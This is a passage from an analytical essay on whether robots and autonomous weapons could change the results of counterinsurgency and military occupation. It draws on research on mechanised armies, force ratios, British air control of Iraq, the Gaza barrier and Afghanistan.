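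Strikes and raids alone have a poor record of replacing governments. The Taliban fell in 2001 and Gaddafi in 2011 under American or allied bombing, but in both cases local fighters took the capital. In Venezuela, where no local fighters did so, the government survived the loss of its president. In Iran, the government survived even the killing of the supreme leader.

Autonomous weapons would not have changed these results by saving American lives, because the United States lost very few people. They could have made the strikes cheaper and more numerous. That would help most against groups like those in Pakistan, where constant pressure reduced violence while it lasted. Against a government that has already decided it can survive the bombing, they would most likely prolong the campaign.

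## What do mechanised armies show about machines against insurgents?

An intervener that cannot get what it wants from a distance has to send in forces to hold ground, and they are likely to face insurgents. No army has yet fought insurgents with a mostly robotic force, but armies have been replacing soldiers with trucks, tanks and helicopters for a century. Political scientists have tried to measure whether this mechanisation helped against insurgents, and the best-known study found that it hurt.

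In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Wilson gathered data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, including at least 100 on each side, in which the insurgents fought as guerrillas.

They scored each war by what happened to the insurgents' demands. The state wins if it defeats the insurgents without making real concessions, draws if it grants some of their demands, and loses if it grants all or nearly all of them. Great powers won about 81% of these wars before the First World War and about 40% after it, even though they had become much richer and better armed.

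For the wars from 1918 to 2005, Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle in the state's army. They estimated that moving from the least to the most mechanised army cut the chance of victory by about 50%, and that being a foreign occupier cut it by 59%. Their estimates account for other factors that might matter, such as terrain, the state's power and outside support for the insurgents.

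The uncertainty range for the first figure is 7% to 89%. At one end, mechanisation would hardly matter, and at the other it would make victory very unlikely, so the data are much better evidence that mechanisation hurts than of how much.

States that used many helicopters did even worse, winning 4 of 32 wars (13%), while states without them won 41 of 103 (40%). Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. But the states that can afford fleets of helicopters are also the ones that fight far from home against well-supplied enemies, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

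### Why vehicles might help insurgents

Regular soldiers wear uniforms and operate in large units, but insurgents are hard to tell from the civilians they live among. This is called the identification problem. Suppose 20 of the 200 young men in a village are insurgents. A unit that detains young men at random will detain, on average, nine innocent men for every insurgent. If neighbours give it names that are right half the time, it will detain one innocent man for every insurgent.

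Lyall and Wilson argue that vehicles cut an army off from those neighbours, in five steps:

1. Nineteenth-century armies bought or seized much of their food and fodder locally, so their soldiers dealt with local people all the time. A mechanised army runs on fuel and spare parts that arrive by convoy.
2. Vehicles need crews, mechanics and space. The army has fewer infantry to send on patrol, and it lives on large bases away from the towns.
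3. Soldiers leave these bases inside their vehicles, so they seldom talk to anyone and learn little about who is who.
4. Without that knowledge, they must either use force against whole groups of people or leave the insurgents alone.
5. Both choices push undecided people towards the insurgents. Staying loyal does not protect a family from a village-wide sweep, and informing is too dangerous if the army drives back to base at night.

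In *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, Caverley and Sechser (2017) describe the same dilemma as the fourth step and find that civil wars last longer when the government's army is more mechanised. This fits the mechanism quite well, since an army that insurgents cannot defeat but that cannot find them has no obvious way to finish the war.

There is direct evidence for part of the fifth step. Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro (2021) used declassified records of tips to coalition forces in Iraq, and found that people gave fewer tips after the coalition killed civilians and more after insurgents did. But indiscriminate force may not always produce more insurgent attacks. In another 2009 paper, Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that had not been shelled, and found that attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative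 to the others. Terror may suppress an insurgency for a time, at least for a government willing to use it as freely as Russia did.

### Two American divisions in Iraq

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq from spring 2003 to early 2004. The 101st Airborne Division, a light force under General David Petraeus, held the area around Mosul. The 4th Infantry Division, which despite its name was built around tanks and armoured fighting vehicles, held the area around Tikrit and Kirkuk. The two divisions served in the same army at the same time and under the same headquarters, so comparing them removes many of the differences between whole wars.

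The 101st patrolled on foot, lived close to the population and spent heavily on local projects. The 4th relied more on vehicles, large sweeps and artillery. Mosul, where the 101st was based, stayed relatively calm for most of the year, while the insurgency grew around Tikrit, where the 4th operated. Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the difference to the information the 101st collected through contact with residents.

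The two areas differed in ways unrelated to vehicles. Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, and its people had lost the most from the invasion. The 101st also had more helicopters than any other division in the American army, although the theory treats helicopters as a disadvantage. The 4th could collect information too, and it found Saddam in December 2003 after months of working through relatives and bodyguards. Wilson had served as a planner for the 101st, so he had an inside view of one side of the comparison.

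The calm in Mosul did not last. A much smaller force replaced the 101st Airborne in early 2004, and that November insurgents overran police stations across the city while most of the police deserted. Contact with residents may work only while it continues, or the 101st may have had less influence than it seemed to.

### One number for a whole army

The statistical study and the Iraq comparison measure different things. The study gives the United States one level of mechanisation for each war, based on the ratio of soldiers to vehicles across its whole military, so Mosul and Tikrit would get the same number. In Vietnam the United States fought mostly with infantry and left most of its armoured divisions in Germany and at home, but the ratio includes their tanks.

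Random errors tend to make an estimate smaller than the true effect, but errors like this are not random, because a national ratio also reflects wealth. Rich states own many vehicles whatever they send to a particular war, and they differ from poor states in many other ways.

Niel Smith, who had served in Iraq with an armoured brigade, and Nathan Toronto rejected the finding in *It's All the Rage* (2010). They argued that mechanisation does not explain the results of counterinsurgency, because a unit with vehicles can adapt how it fights, including by getting out of them. In an MIT thesis, Moyer (2011) tested whether mechanisation hurts counterinsurgency across Iraq's provinces and found little support for the idea. Moyer also noted that violence fell in 2007 although the American army had as many vehicles as before. But more troops had arrived and many Sunni tribes had changed sides, which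 might also have affected violence that year.

Individual American units in Iraq show how weak the link between equipment and results was.

| Unit | Place | Equipment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101st Airborne Division | Mosul, 2003–04 | Light infantry, helicopters | Relative calm, then collapse after it left |
| 4th Infantry Division | Tikrit, 2003–04 | Tanks, armoured vehicles | Growing insurgency |
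| 82nd Airborne Division | Fallujah, 2003–04 | Light infantry | Insurgents controlled the city by April 2004 |
| 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment | Tal Afar, 2005–06 | Tanks, armoured vehicles | Large fall in violence |
| 1st Brigade, 1st Armored Division | Ramadi, 2006–07 | Tanks, armoured vehicles | Steady fall in violence |

Light infantry in Fallujah had plenty of contact with the population, with very bad results. In April 2003, soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division fired into a protest and killed 17 people, by Human Rights Watch's count. The 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment also served in western Iraq in 2003 and 2004, while the insurgency there was growing. A year later it did much better in Tal Afar with the same kind of vehicles, after its new commander, Colonel H. R. McMaster, had retrained it.

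### Which comes first, information or control?

Lee (2025), in *Counterinsurgency Myths & Methods*, interviewed officers who served in Tal Afar, a city near the Syrian border, and disputes American officials' claim that it proved that winning over the population works. When McMaster's regiment took over in May 2005, the light unit it replaced could no longer enter the city without unacceptable losses. Informants were unreliable, and surveillance equipment gave an equally incomplete picture. McMaster's officers decided they had to "fight for information", so they drove tanks through the streets, drew fire and learned from it where the insurgents were.

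That August the army built an earth wall about 12 miles long around the city. The assault began on 2 September with 40 bombing raids in one night, and the first three days of fighting killed more than 150 insurgents. After most residents of one district left on the army's orders, tanks moved in, and a company of paratroopers searched the houses in streets too narrow for a tank. Six Americans died in the operation. The regiment then set up 26 outposts inside the city. Informants became reliable and police recruitment succeeded only after that.

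Lee considers it a myth that foot patrols are the most effective method, at least before an army has secured an area. Lee argues that residents start to talk once they expect the army to win and to stay. Lyall and Wilson argue largely the opposite, that contact with residents produces the information that allows an army to win. Both can be true at different stages, which is roughly what Van Wie, an American infantry officer, proposes in *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*. Van Wie argues that armour is worth its disadvantages while insurgents are strong enough to hold streets, but that once they hide, tips matter more than protection and soldiers should increasingly go on foot.

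Van Wie's main example is Ramadi, where insurgents controlled most of the city and made nearly 100 attacks a day when the 1st Brigade of the 1st Armored Division arrived in 2006. The brigade used tanks to clear districts one at a time, then set up 12 outposts and patrolled more on foot. Violence declined steadily over nine months. In eight of those months, American forces caused 35 recorded incidents of harm to civilians. The previous brigade had caused 52 in twelve months, almost the same monthly rate, although it had largely stayed out of the city.

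Neither case proves that vehicles brought success. In both cities, the army accepted the risk of living among residents. In Ramadi, Sunni sheikhs also turned against al-Qaeda and sent their men to join the police. About 8,000 soldiers took part in the assault on Tal Afar, far more per inhabitant than most occupied cities get, and Lee thinks the separation of Sunnis and Shias into different districts also helped. In March 2007, a year after the regiment left, truck bombs killed about 150 people in Tal Afar, and Shia police officers murdered dozens of Sunnis in revenge.

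### Do armoured units kill more civilians?

*Excessive Force or Armored Restraint* (Van Wie and Walden, 2023) found that mechanised American and British ground units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot from 2004 to 2008. Van Wie estimates that the difference probably spared hundreds of Iraqis. If mechanised armies know less, we would expect them to kill more civilians. The study compared the equipment of the units in each district, month by month, with the number of civilians that coalition forces harmed. This avoids the problem with the national ratio, because it counts the vehicles that were actually there.

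They offer three reasons. An armoured vehicle's stabilised gun is more accurate than one an infantryman carries. Its commander can check a target before the gunner fires. A crew protected from small-arms fire has time to think, whereas soldiers in the open have to shoot back at once and may call in artillery or aircraft. These reasons would probably not apply to an army that wants to kill civilians, or to crews facing modern anti-tank missiles. Commanders may also have sent armoured units to different kinds of places from other units, and accounting for every such difference is hard.

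In *Rage and the Machines*, Mehrl (2023) studied civil wars around the world from 1989 to 2016 and tested whether killings of civilians within each conflict changed as the national army became more or less mechanised. Mehrl measured mechanisation as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers. Going from no armoured vehicles to about one for every 21 soldiers was associated with around 80 fewer deliberate killings of civilians by the government each year, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Mechanisation also made no clear difference to the number of civilians who died in the fighting itself.

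Rebels did kill more civilians. The same increase in mechanisation was associated with 190 more of these deaths each year in the simpler model, and 590 more in the one that accounts for factors such as population and income. Mehrl argues that armour makes the army stronger, so civilians start to lean towards the likely winner, and rebels respond by using violence to extract supplies and punish informers.

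Mehrl takes these results as a sign that two effects cancel out, with the army losing information but gaining strength. But mechanisation may also have no effect, or the data may be too coarse to detect one. Armies change their equipment slowly, and the figures exist only for every second year, so Mehrl had to fill in the years between. The finding about rebels is firmer, and it is directly relevant to an intervener that uses machines. Insurgents who cannot hurt the occupier may attack the people who work with it. Shaver and Shapiro's results suggest that such attacks should bring the occupier more tips, provided that it has someone to receive them and can protect informants.

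### Other reasons states stopped winning

Mechanisation coincided with other changes, including the spread of nationalism through the colonies in the first half of the twentieth century. Newspapers, political parties and the idea that peoples should govern themselves spread with it. A rebellion that might once have been one ruler's quarrel with a colonial governor became a national cause, and the colonial power could no longer end it by defeating or buying off one ruler. This makes it hard to separate the effects of nationalism and mechanisation using data on whole wars.

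Chinese weapons and training helped the Viet Minh defeat France at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and Pakistan gave the Taliban refuge after 2001. Lyall and Wilson found that states are less likely to win when insurgents have such outside support, and that more mechanised armies are less likely to win even after accounting for it.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) attributes the trend to strategy. He collected wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times stronger than the other, and classed each side's strategy as direct if it attacked the enemy's armed forces, or indirect if it wore down the enemy's will, as guerrilla warfare does. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of those in which one was direct and the other indirect. Weak states and movements learned to avoid open battle, which would explain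 why strong armies started losing without becoming worse.

His figures also show that the decline began too early for vehicles to be the whole cause. The weak side won 12% of these wars between 1800 and 1849 and 21% between 1850 and 1899, before any army had trucks or tanks. Its share rose to 35% in the next half-century and 55% after 1950. His set of wars differs from Lyall and Wilson's because it includes some conventional ones.

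In *Networks of Domination* (2014), the political scientist Paul MacDonald argues that colonial conquest succeeded when the conqueror had ties to local elites willing to collaborate, an explanation that fits the identification problem better. On the eve of the 1857 rebellion, Britain's forces in India contained more than 200,000 Indian soldiers and only about 45,000 Europeans. Local troops spoke the languages, and local rulers knew whom to arrest. On this view, nineteenth-century armies knew more because they were partly made up of local people, and their lack of vehicles was incidental.

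In a 2010 study of Chechnya, Lyall compared village sweeps by Russian troops with similar sweeps by Chechens fighting on Russia's side, and found about 40% fewer insurgent attacks after the Chechen ones. The Chechen units could use their own networks to find insurgents and threaten their families. The result supports the central part of Lyall and Wilson's argument, that information decides wars against insurgents, but suggests that what matters is who collects it.

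### How far can the statistics go?

Controls cannot adjust for a cause that nobody has measured, and the most worrying one here is how much the state cares about the war. Caverley argued that democracies send machines in place of soldiers when the average voter has little at stake. In a hypothetical set of 100 wars, half of them important to the state, it wins 60% of the important ones and 30% of the others, whatever equipment it uses. If machine-heavy forces fight 40 of the unimportant wars and 10 of the important ones, they will win 36% of their wars, while forces with few machines will win 54% of the rest. A researcher who could not observe how much each war mattered would wrongly conclude that machines lower the chance of winning by 18 percentage points.

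The 1,000-death minimum could distort the results in the same direction. If helicopters and armoured vehicles help a government crush a rebellion in its first weeks, before 1,000 people have died, the data exclude that success and cover only wars that the machines did not end quickly.

Despite these problems, the studies of whole wars do rule out a large general advantage over insurgents from replacing soldiers with machines. Such an advantage should have appeared somewhere in a century of wars, and none of the studies found one. The penalty for foreign occupiers is also hard to attribute to equipment, since Lyall and Wilson estimated it after accounting for mechanisation. The studies cannot settle whether the same army, in the same war, would have done better with fewer vehicles. Comparisons within Iraq come closer to answering that, but they cover a single war in which American units rarely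 stayed much more than a year.

### From tanks to robots

A robotic force could have far less contact with local people than a mechanised one. In 2007 the American military was sending heavier armoured vehicles to Iraq and buying guns that soldiers could fire by remote control from inside, instead of standing exposed in a turret. Government Executive's *Costly Protection* (2007) said there would soon be "no Americans visible at all", and called these sensible protective steps "deadly to a counterinsurgency effort". A patrol of autonomous machines would have no Americans inside either. If Lyall and Wilson's five steps are right, such a force should know even less about the people around it than an armoured division did.

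But tanks are an imperfect model for robots, partly because tanks take soldiers away from foot patrols to drive, load and repair them. Robots that guard bases and carry supplies could free soldiers to spend more time with residents. An intervener that used robots this way would have more contact with residents than a mechanised army does, but it would have to accept more casualties. In Hinton's argument, avoiding casualties is the main political attraction of robots.

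Robots also carry sensors that tanks did not. A tank crew sees little of a street and keeps no record of it, whereas a fleet of machines could film every street and compare one day with the next. The surveillance available in Tal Afar in 2005 could not replace contact with residents, but it was primitive by today's standards, and whether automated surveillance could do so now is an open question. Robots could also use translation software to question people in the local language. But a useful informant usually wants something in return, such as money, a cousin's release or protection from the neighbours, and has to believe that whoever makes the promise can keep it.

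The third difference favours robots more clearly. If Van Wie and Walden are right that protected crews kill fewer civilians because they have time to think, a machine that cannot be afraid could go further and hold its fire until it was certain, provided the army programmed it that way and accepted losing more machines. This would help it tell who is shooting in a gunfight, but would do little to identify a man who buried a bomb last night and is now selling vegetables, which is harder.

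How much a robotic force loses by having no contact with residents therefore depends partly on whether control of the streets brings information or requires it, a point on which Lee disagrees with Lyall and Wilson. If residents start to talk once somebody controls the streets, machines on every corner, day and night, might be enough to start the flow of information. A city where insurgents no longer dared to visit informers after dark would be a real improvement on most of Iraq in 2005. If the information has to come first, the machines would be guarding streets without being able to tell insurgents from other residents. No army has yet tried to hold a city this way, so neither side can cite a case.

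MacDonald's argument raises a different problem. Colonial powers recruited local soldiers largely because they could not afford enough of their own. An intervener with plenty of cheap machines would need local allies less and might not share power with them. It could then lack people who know whom to arrest, and locals with a stake in the government it wants to leave behind. Recruiting local forces does not guarantee a lasting settlement, since the Afghan army that the United States spent twenty years building collapsed within weeks in 2021. But a settlement seems unlikely to last without them.

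## Could machines do the work of an occupying army?

An occupying army spends most of its time on work other than fighting. The Washington Examiner's *Force Size and Stability Operations* (2006) quotes James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, who described the army's objective as "not to destroy an enemy but to provide security for residents". Residents have to feel safe enough to go about their business and to support a government of their own. Today's machines can do parts of the work of providing that security.

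| Task | What machines can take over in 2026 | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding bases, bridges and pipelines | Most of the watching, and firing remotely operated guns | Deciding whom to let in; repairs |
| Patrols | Watching streets from the air, driving set routes | Talking to residents, going indoors |
| Convoys | Much of the driving, especially behind a crewed lead vehicle | Loading, towing wrecks, getting through a crowd |
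| Searches | Looking for explosives, checking a room before soldiers enter | Searching people and cupboards |
| Detention | Cameras, locks, identity checks | Arresting people alive, feeding them, deciding whom to release |
| Policing | Recording, matching faces and number plates, translating | Taking complaints, making arrests, giving evidence |
| Settling disputes | Translating, searching land records | Giving a ruling that both sides accept |
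| Training local forces | Simulators, translated lessons | Judging which officers are honest, going into combat with them |
| Running services | Planning, paperwork, monitoring a power grid | Mending pipes, teaching, treating patients |

Machines do best at surveillance and transport, which occupy a large part of any army. Peter Krause wrote in *Troop Levels in Stability Operations* (MIT Center for International Studies, 2007) that only about 60,000 of the 152,000 American troops in Iraq in early 2007 were combat troops. Robots that drive lorries and guard fences could have replaced many of the other 92,000, although the robots would have needed mechanics.

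Most of the jobs in the last column end with somebody accepting a decision or being taken into custody alive. A machine can kill a suspect, but it can't yet handcuff and search one. An occupier with many machines and few soldiers would have to choose more often between killing suspects and leaving them alone, much like the mechanised armies that Lyall and Wilson describe.

A movement that can settle disputes, such as who owns a field, is already governing. In Afghanistan, the United States paid for a formal court system that was slow, corrupt and foreign to village custom, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of SIGAR, the US inspector general for the reconstruction. Women who went to these courts to escape violent husbands could be charged with sex outside marriage. Many villagers used the Taliban's courts instead because the judges ruled quickly and fighters enforced the rulings. Software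 could have read the government's case files faster, but people avoided its judges for other reasons.

### How many people does an occupation need?

Planners usually start from the force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants of the territory they want to control. They count inhabitants because guards and checkpoints have to be wherever people live, whether or not insurgents turn up. Richard Clutterbuck, a British officer who wrote about the war in Malaya, called it "a dangerous illusion" to count soldiers per guerrilla instead.

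*Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995) compares the size of forces in past operations with the local population. For reference, the United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people. The American force that policed occupied Germany from 1946 had 2.2 per 1,000, India had 5.7 in its campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab, and the United States had 6.6 in the Dominican Republic in 1965. Britain had about 20 in both Malaya and Northern Ireland. Nearly two thirds of the 111,000 personnel in Malaya were police and special constables rather than soldiers.

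Later writers turned the two British cases into a rule of 20 per 1,000, and the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave that figure as the minimum many people recommend. But Quinlivan had called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and said that numbers alone do not guarantee success. Krause pointed out that Germany, Punjab and the Dominican Republic became stable with far fewer, while France exceeded 20 in Algeria and still failed.

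The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule in 2011 on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Campaigns with more personnel per inhabitant were modestly more likely to succeed, but he found no reliable threshold, at 20 or anywhere else, above which success became likely. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) compares seven statistical studies, three of which found no meaningful relationship between troop density and outcome. Those that found one include Friedman's and a study of 41 conflicts by IDA, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. The studies may disagree partly because governments send more troops to wars that are going badly, which would hide some of the benefit of extra troops.

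The rule of 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents gives a sense of scale, though it cannot predict who wins. A country of 40 million people, roughly the population of Afghanistan in 2021, would require 800,000 security personnel. If machines filled 60% of the posts, the force would still need 320,000 people, nearly twice the roughly 170,000 troops the United States had in Iraq at its peak in 2007.

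| Share of posts that machines fill | People still needed | Foreign troops, if local forces supply half of the people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| 60% | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| 90% | 80,000 | 40,000 |

An occupier also has to rotate its soldiers. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of an army's infantry is away on six-month tours at any time, each soldier gets only a year at home between tours. In 2003 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States could keep 67,000 to 106,000 troops in Iraq indefinitely if it rotated all its ground combat units, according to an extract reposted by CASI, a campaign against sanctions on Iraq. The United States kept many more there for several years, partly by lengthening tours to 15 months.

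Against that estimate, automating the last posts matters most. If machines filled 60% of the posts, the occupation would need 480,000 fewer people but would still be far larger than the United States could sustain. Raising the machines' share from 80% to 90% would save only 80,000 people, but it would make the occupation small enough to sustain even without local help.

If machines did 90% of the work, they would replace 720,000 people. Because they don't sleep, each might replace four people working in shifts, which would mean 180,000 machines. With one mechanic for every ten machines, the occupier would need 18,000 people on top of the remaining 80,000, and the total of 98,000 is still just sustainable. With one for every five, the total would be 116,000, which is over the limit. The rate at which robots have broken down or been hit in Ukraine suggests that one for every five is at least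 as likely.

A bigger difficulty with reaching 90% is policing. Policing 40 million people at the American rate takes 92,000 officers, and that rate is for a country at peace with working courts. The occupier would have only 80,000 people left for everything. It could reach 90% only if machines or local police did work that rich countries still give to their own officers. The whole calculation therefore depends on finding local people who will serve, which is a political problem.

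### Britain's air control of Iraq

In the 1920s Britain used aircraft to do some of the work of an occupying army in Iraq. In 1920 a revolt had spread across much of the country, which Britain had taken from the Ottoman Empire, and suppressing it cost about £40 million. Winston Churchill, who became colonial secretary the next year, wanted to hold Iraq for less. In October 1922 the Royal Air Force took command there with eight squadrons. When a tribe attacked its neighbours, sheltered rebels or refused to pay taxes, aircraft warned it to comply and bombed its villages and herds if it did not.

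Annual British military spending in Iraq fell from more than £20 million in 1921–22 to around £4 million later in the decade. Some of this saving would have come anyway, since much of the garrison was there because of the revolt. But Iraq had about three million people, so the later rule of 20 personnel per 1,000 inhabitants would have required 60,000, and Britain and its local allies managed with far fewer.

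The air force also relied on ground forces. It had its own armoured cars and, at first, several battalions of British and Indian infantry. British officers also commanded the Iraq Levies, recruited largely from the Assyrian Christian minority, while a new Iraqi army and police force took over more of the work each year. Intelligence officers lived in the countryside and told the squadrons whom to bomb. In the Kurdish north, aircraft repeatedly bombed the town of Sulaymaniyah, the base of the rebel leader Sheikh Mahmud Barzanji, but ground troops had to reoccupy it. Barzanji kept returning to the fight until 1931.

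The bombing was also brutal. Arthur Harris, then a squadron commander in Iraq, reported in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people.

Air control worked quite well for Britain as a way to control Iraq, a poor, mostly rural country, for ten years, but its political results were less secure. Iraq became independent in 1932 under a friendly king, and Britain kept air bases there. In 1941 a coup brought in a hostile government, and Britain had to invade again to remove it. The monarchy lasted until 1958, when army officers overthrew it and killed the royal family.

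### The Gaza barrier

Israel has gone further than any other state in automating guard duty. It withdrew its soldiers and settlers from inside Gaza in 2005, and in 2021 it finished a new barrier around the territory, which was about 65 kilometres long and cost around $1.1 billion. The barrier had a high fence, radar, cameras and underground sensors to detect tunnels. Towers along it held remotely operated machine guns. Soldiers in nearby bases watched the border on screens and decided when to fire.

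On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets to drive Israeli soldiers into shelters. Small drones dropped explosives on the cameras, communication towers and guns along the Gaza border fence. Fighters then broke through the fence in dozens of places with explosives and bulldozers, and overran the base at Nahal Oz, where many of the soldiers who watched the camera feeds worked. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people that day and took 251 hostages. In some places Israeli troops took many hours to arrive.

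The technology was only part of the failure. For months, soldiers who watched the border had reported unusual training on the other side, but their superiors had discounted the reports. Israel had also moved troops from the Gaza border to the West Bank. Commanders felt safe keeping few soldiers behind the barrier because it had so reliably stopped small groups.

Autonomous guns would have solved one of these problems, because they could have kept firing after the communication towers went down and the operators had fled or died. But they would not have survived explosives any better than the remotely operated guns did. An occupier's guard posts would also be harder to defend than this barrier, because they would stand among the population, with no empty strip of land in front of them.

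### Is staffing what decides occupations?

*Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004), the best-known comparison of occupations, attributes their success mainly to politics. It defines an occupation as temporary control of territory by a state that does not claim it permanently. Of 24 occupations since 1815, Edelstein judged seven successful, four mixed and thirteen failures. Six of the seven successes began at the end of the Second World War.

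Numbers of troops do not explain this pattern well. The United States began the occupation of Japan with 450,000 troops for more than 70 million people, or about six per 1,000, and it soon needed far fewer in Germany. Edelstein argues that an occupier needs time, because rebuilding a state is slow. But a long occupation angers the population and tires the occupier. Three conditions make both sides more patient:

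- **The population wants help.** Where a war had wrecked the country and people accepted that they needed the occupier to rebuild it, five of seven occupations succeeded. Where they did not need help, eleven of thirteen failed.
- **Both sides fear the same outside enemy.** All seven occupations with such an enemy succeeded at least partly. In Germany and Japan the enemy was the Soviet Union. Of the eleven that faced no such threat, only one fully succeeded.
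- **The occupier's promise to leave is believable.** People resist less if they expect to govern themselves again soon.

These judgments rest on few cases, and the conditions tended to appear together after 1945, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Edelstein also judged success relative to cost. By that measure, machines would turn some failures into successes by lowering the occupier's costs, even if nothing changed in the occupied country.

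Machines would make the occupier more patient, which addresses half of the problem Edelstein describes. They would do little to make the population more patient, and might make it less so. Edelstein argues that a deadline for leaving is believable only if the occupier would suffer for breaking it. An occupier that loses no soldiers and little money by staying would suffer little, and a population that sees it settling in has more reason to resist early.

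### A government that outlasts the occupier

An occupier controls territory if nobody else can hold ground or govern openly while the occupier is there. A lasting government needs people who will fund it, obey it and fight for it after the occupier leaves. Machines could provide much of the control without creating that support.

More than 40% of states where foreigners impose a new government have a civil war within ten years, the political scientist Alexander Downes writes in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Foreigners tend to pick states that are already unstable, so the figure alone does not prove that the intervention caused the wars. In his book *Catastrophic Success* (2021), which covers two centuries of cases, Downes concludes that regime change does make civil war more likely. He also concludes that it does not make relations between the intervening and target states more peaceful,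 according to the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies.

Downes gives two main reasons. One is that an invasion scatters the old army, and its soldiers go home with their weapons and no wages. Machines might help, because an occupier could send them to every arms depot and barracks in the first week. The United States had too few troops to do this in Iraq in 2003.

The other reason is that the new ruler has to satisfy both the foreign patron and people at home. If the ruler does what the patron wants, people at home see a puppet, and if the ruler listens to them, the patron may look for someone else. Downes (2021), in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders*, argues that such rulers are more likely to lose power by force, especially when the intervener changes the leader but neglects the country's institutions. Robots guarding the palace might keep a ruler alive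 for years, but they would also make the ruler's dependence on the patron obvious.

The intervention in Afghanistan established control but not a working government. The United States put nearly $90 billion into the country's security forces. In July 2021 President Biden said Afghanistan had 300,000 soldiers and police against about 75,000 Taliban. Khalid Payenda, a former acting finance minister, said the real number was at best 40,000 to 50,000 and the rest were "ghosts", nonexistent people listed on the payroll so that officers could take their wages. If so, Afghanistan had at most about one soldier or police officer per 1,000 inhabitants, half the rate of police in the United States. On 14 August, the day before Kabul fell, the payroll still listed 112,924 police, with 93.5% present for duty, although the Taliban held most of the country.

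An automated Afghan force would have avoided some of these problems, such as desertion and wages claimed for soldiers who didn't exist, but it would probably have had the same underlying weakness. SIGAR found that the United States had modeled the Afghan forces on its own, which made them too complicated to run without American support. The soldiers lost their will to fight when that support was withdrawn. A fleet of robots would have needed foreign engineers and spare parts at least as badly as the Afghan air force did.

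Machines might have let the Americans choose better allies, though. The United States relied on warlords and brutal police chiefs partly because it was short of troops, and some of these men used American forces to settle private quarrels. The British general Nick Carter told the inspector general that Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, had got the coalition to "flatten a whole load of people" by calling them Taliban, which drove others to join the insurgency.

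But holding ground with machines would not have made the Afghan government popular. Only about 10% of eligible voters took part in the 2019 presidential election, and both leading candidates held inaugurations. Foreign donors paid for about three quarters of public spending. Several former officials concluded that no strategy or level of resources would have achieved the United States' aims.

### What if the occupier never leaves?

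If its machines are cheap enough, an occupier could argue that it doesn't need a government that can survive its departure, because it never has to leave. Downes offers some support for this argument, writing that interveners often lack the will to stay and that this "encourages opponents to keep fighting" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, 2011). If cheap machines solved that problem, insurgents would gain nothing by waiting, as Zegart argued about drones.

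Former American officials disagreed in much the same way about Afghanistan. Hugo Llorens, who ran the embassy in Kabul, told SIGAR that a continued presence was affordable and could have brought the Taliban to negotiate. Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency, compared it to the American garrisons in Japan and South Korea. Carter Malkasian, a former adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw very little evidence that Afghan forces would have succeeded even if the withdrawal had not been announced, and said the Taliban would never have agreed to an extended occupation.

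The comparison with South Korea is weak, because its government wants American troops there as protection against North Korea. North Korea is the kind of common enemy Edelstein describes, and Afghanistan had none. But Malkasian's objection is weaker against an occupier with cheap machines. Such an occupier could stay without the Taliban's agreement or an Afghan army able to win, as long as it kept the Taliban out of the cities at a price it was willing to pay. The United States spent $763 billion on fighting in Afghanistan and $145 billion on reconstruction over twenty years, about $45 billion a year. A robotic force that did the same for a tenth of that might stay for a very long time.

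An occupier that set out to replace a government would then end up ruling the country itself, with no end date and even less reason for people there to cooperate. John Tierney, a former congressman, told the inspector general that success in Afghanistan would have taken 900,000 to a million troops and colonising the country. Machines could reduce the number of troops needed, but the occupier would still have to colonise the country.

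That objection would not apply to an intervener that wants only a port, a mine or a strip of border, as in Gartzke's case of conquest. Such an intervener would also need a much smaller force. At 20 personnel per 1,000 residents, an island or oilfield with 50,000 residents takes 1,000 personnel, and an occupier whose machines filled 60% of the posts could hold it with 400 people.

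## Could automated surveillance find the insurgents?

Lyall and Wilson blamed the poor record of mechanised armies on their loss of contact with residents. If cameras, phone records and software could identify fighters without residents' help, a robotic force would not have this weakness. This possibility is the best reason to expect autonomy to change who wins interventions, as well as how often strong states start them.

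Sensors avoid some of the problems of informers, who may lie or settle private scores. Insurgents can also kill informers or threaten their families. Analysts can return to a sensor's recordings later. From 2006 the US Army flew aircraft over Iraq that filmed whole districts at once. After a roadside bomb exploded, analysts could run the film backwards, watch the bomber arrive and see where the car had come from. The work was slow because people had to follow each car by eye.

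In Afghanistan, too, the United States collected far more than its analysts could study. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, revealed in 2014 that the agency was recording nearly every mobile phone call in two countries. WikiLeaks said one of them was Afghanistan. Software can now transcribe, translate and search speech in bulk, so a future intervener would learn much more from similar recordings.

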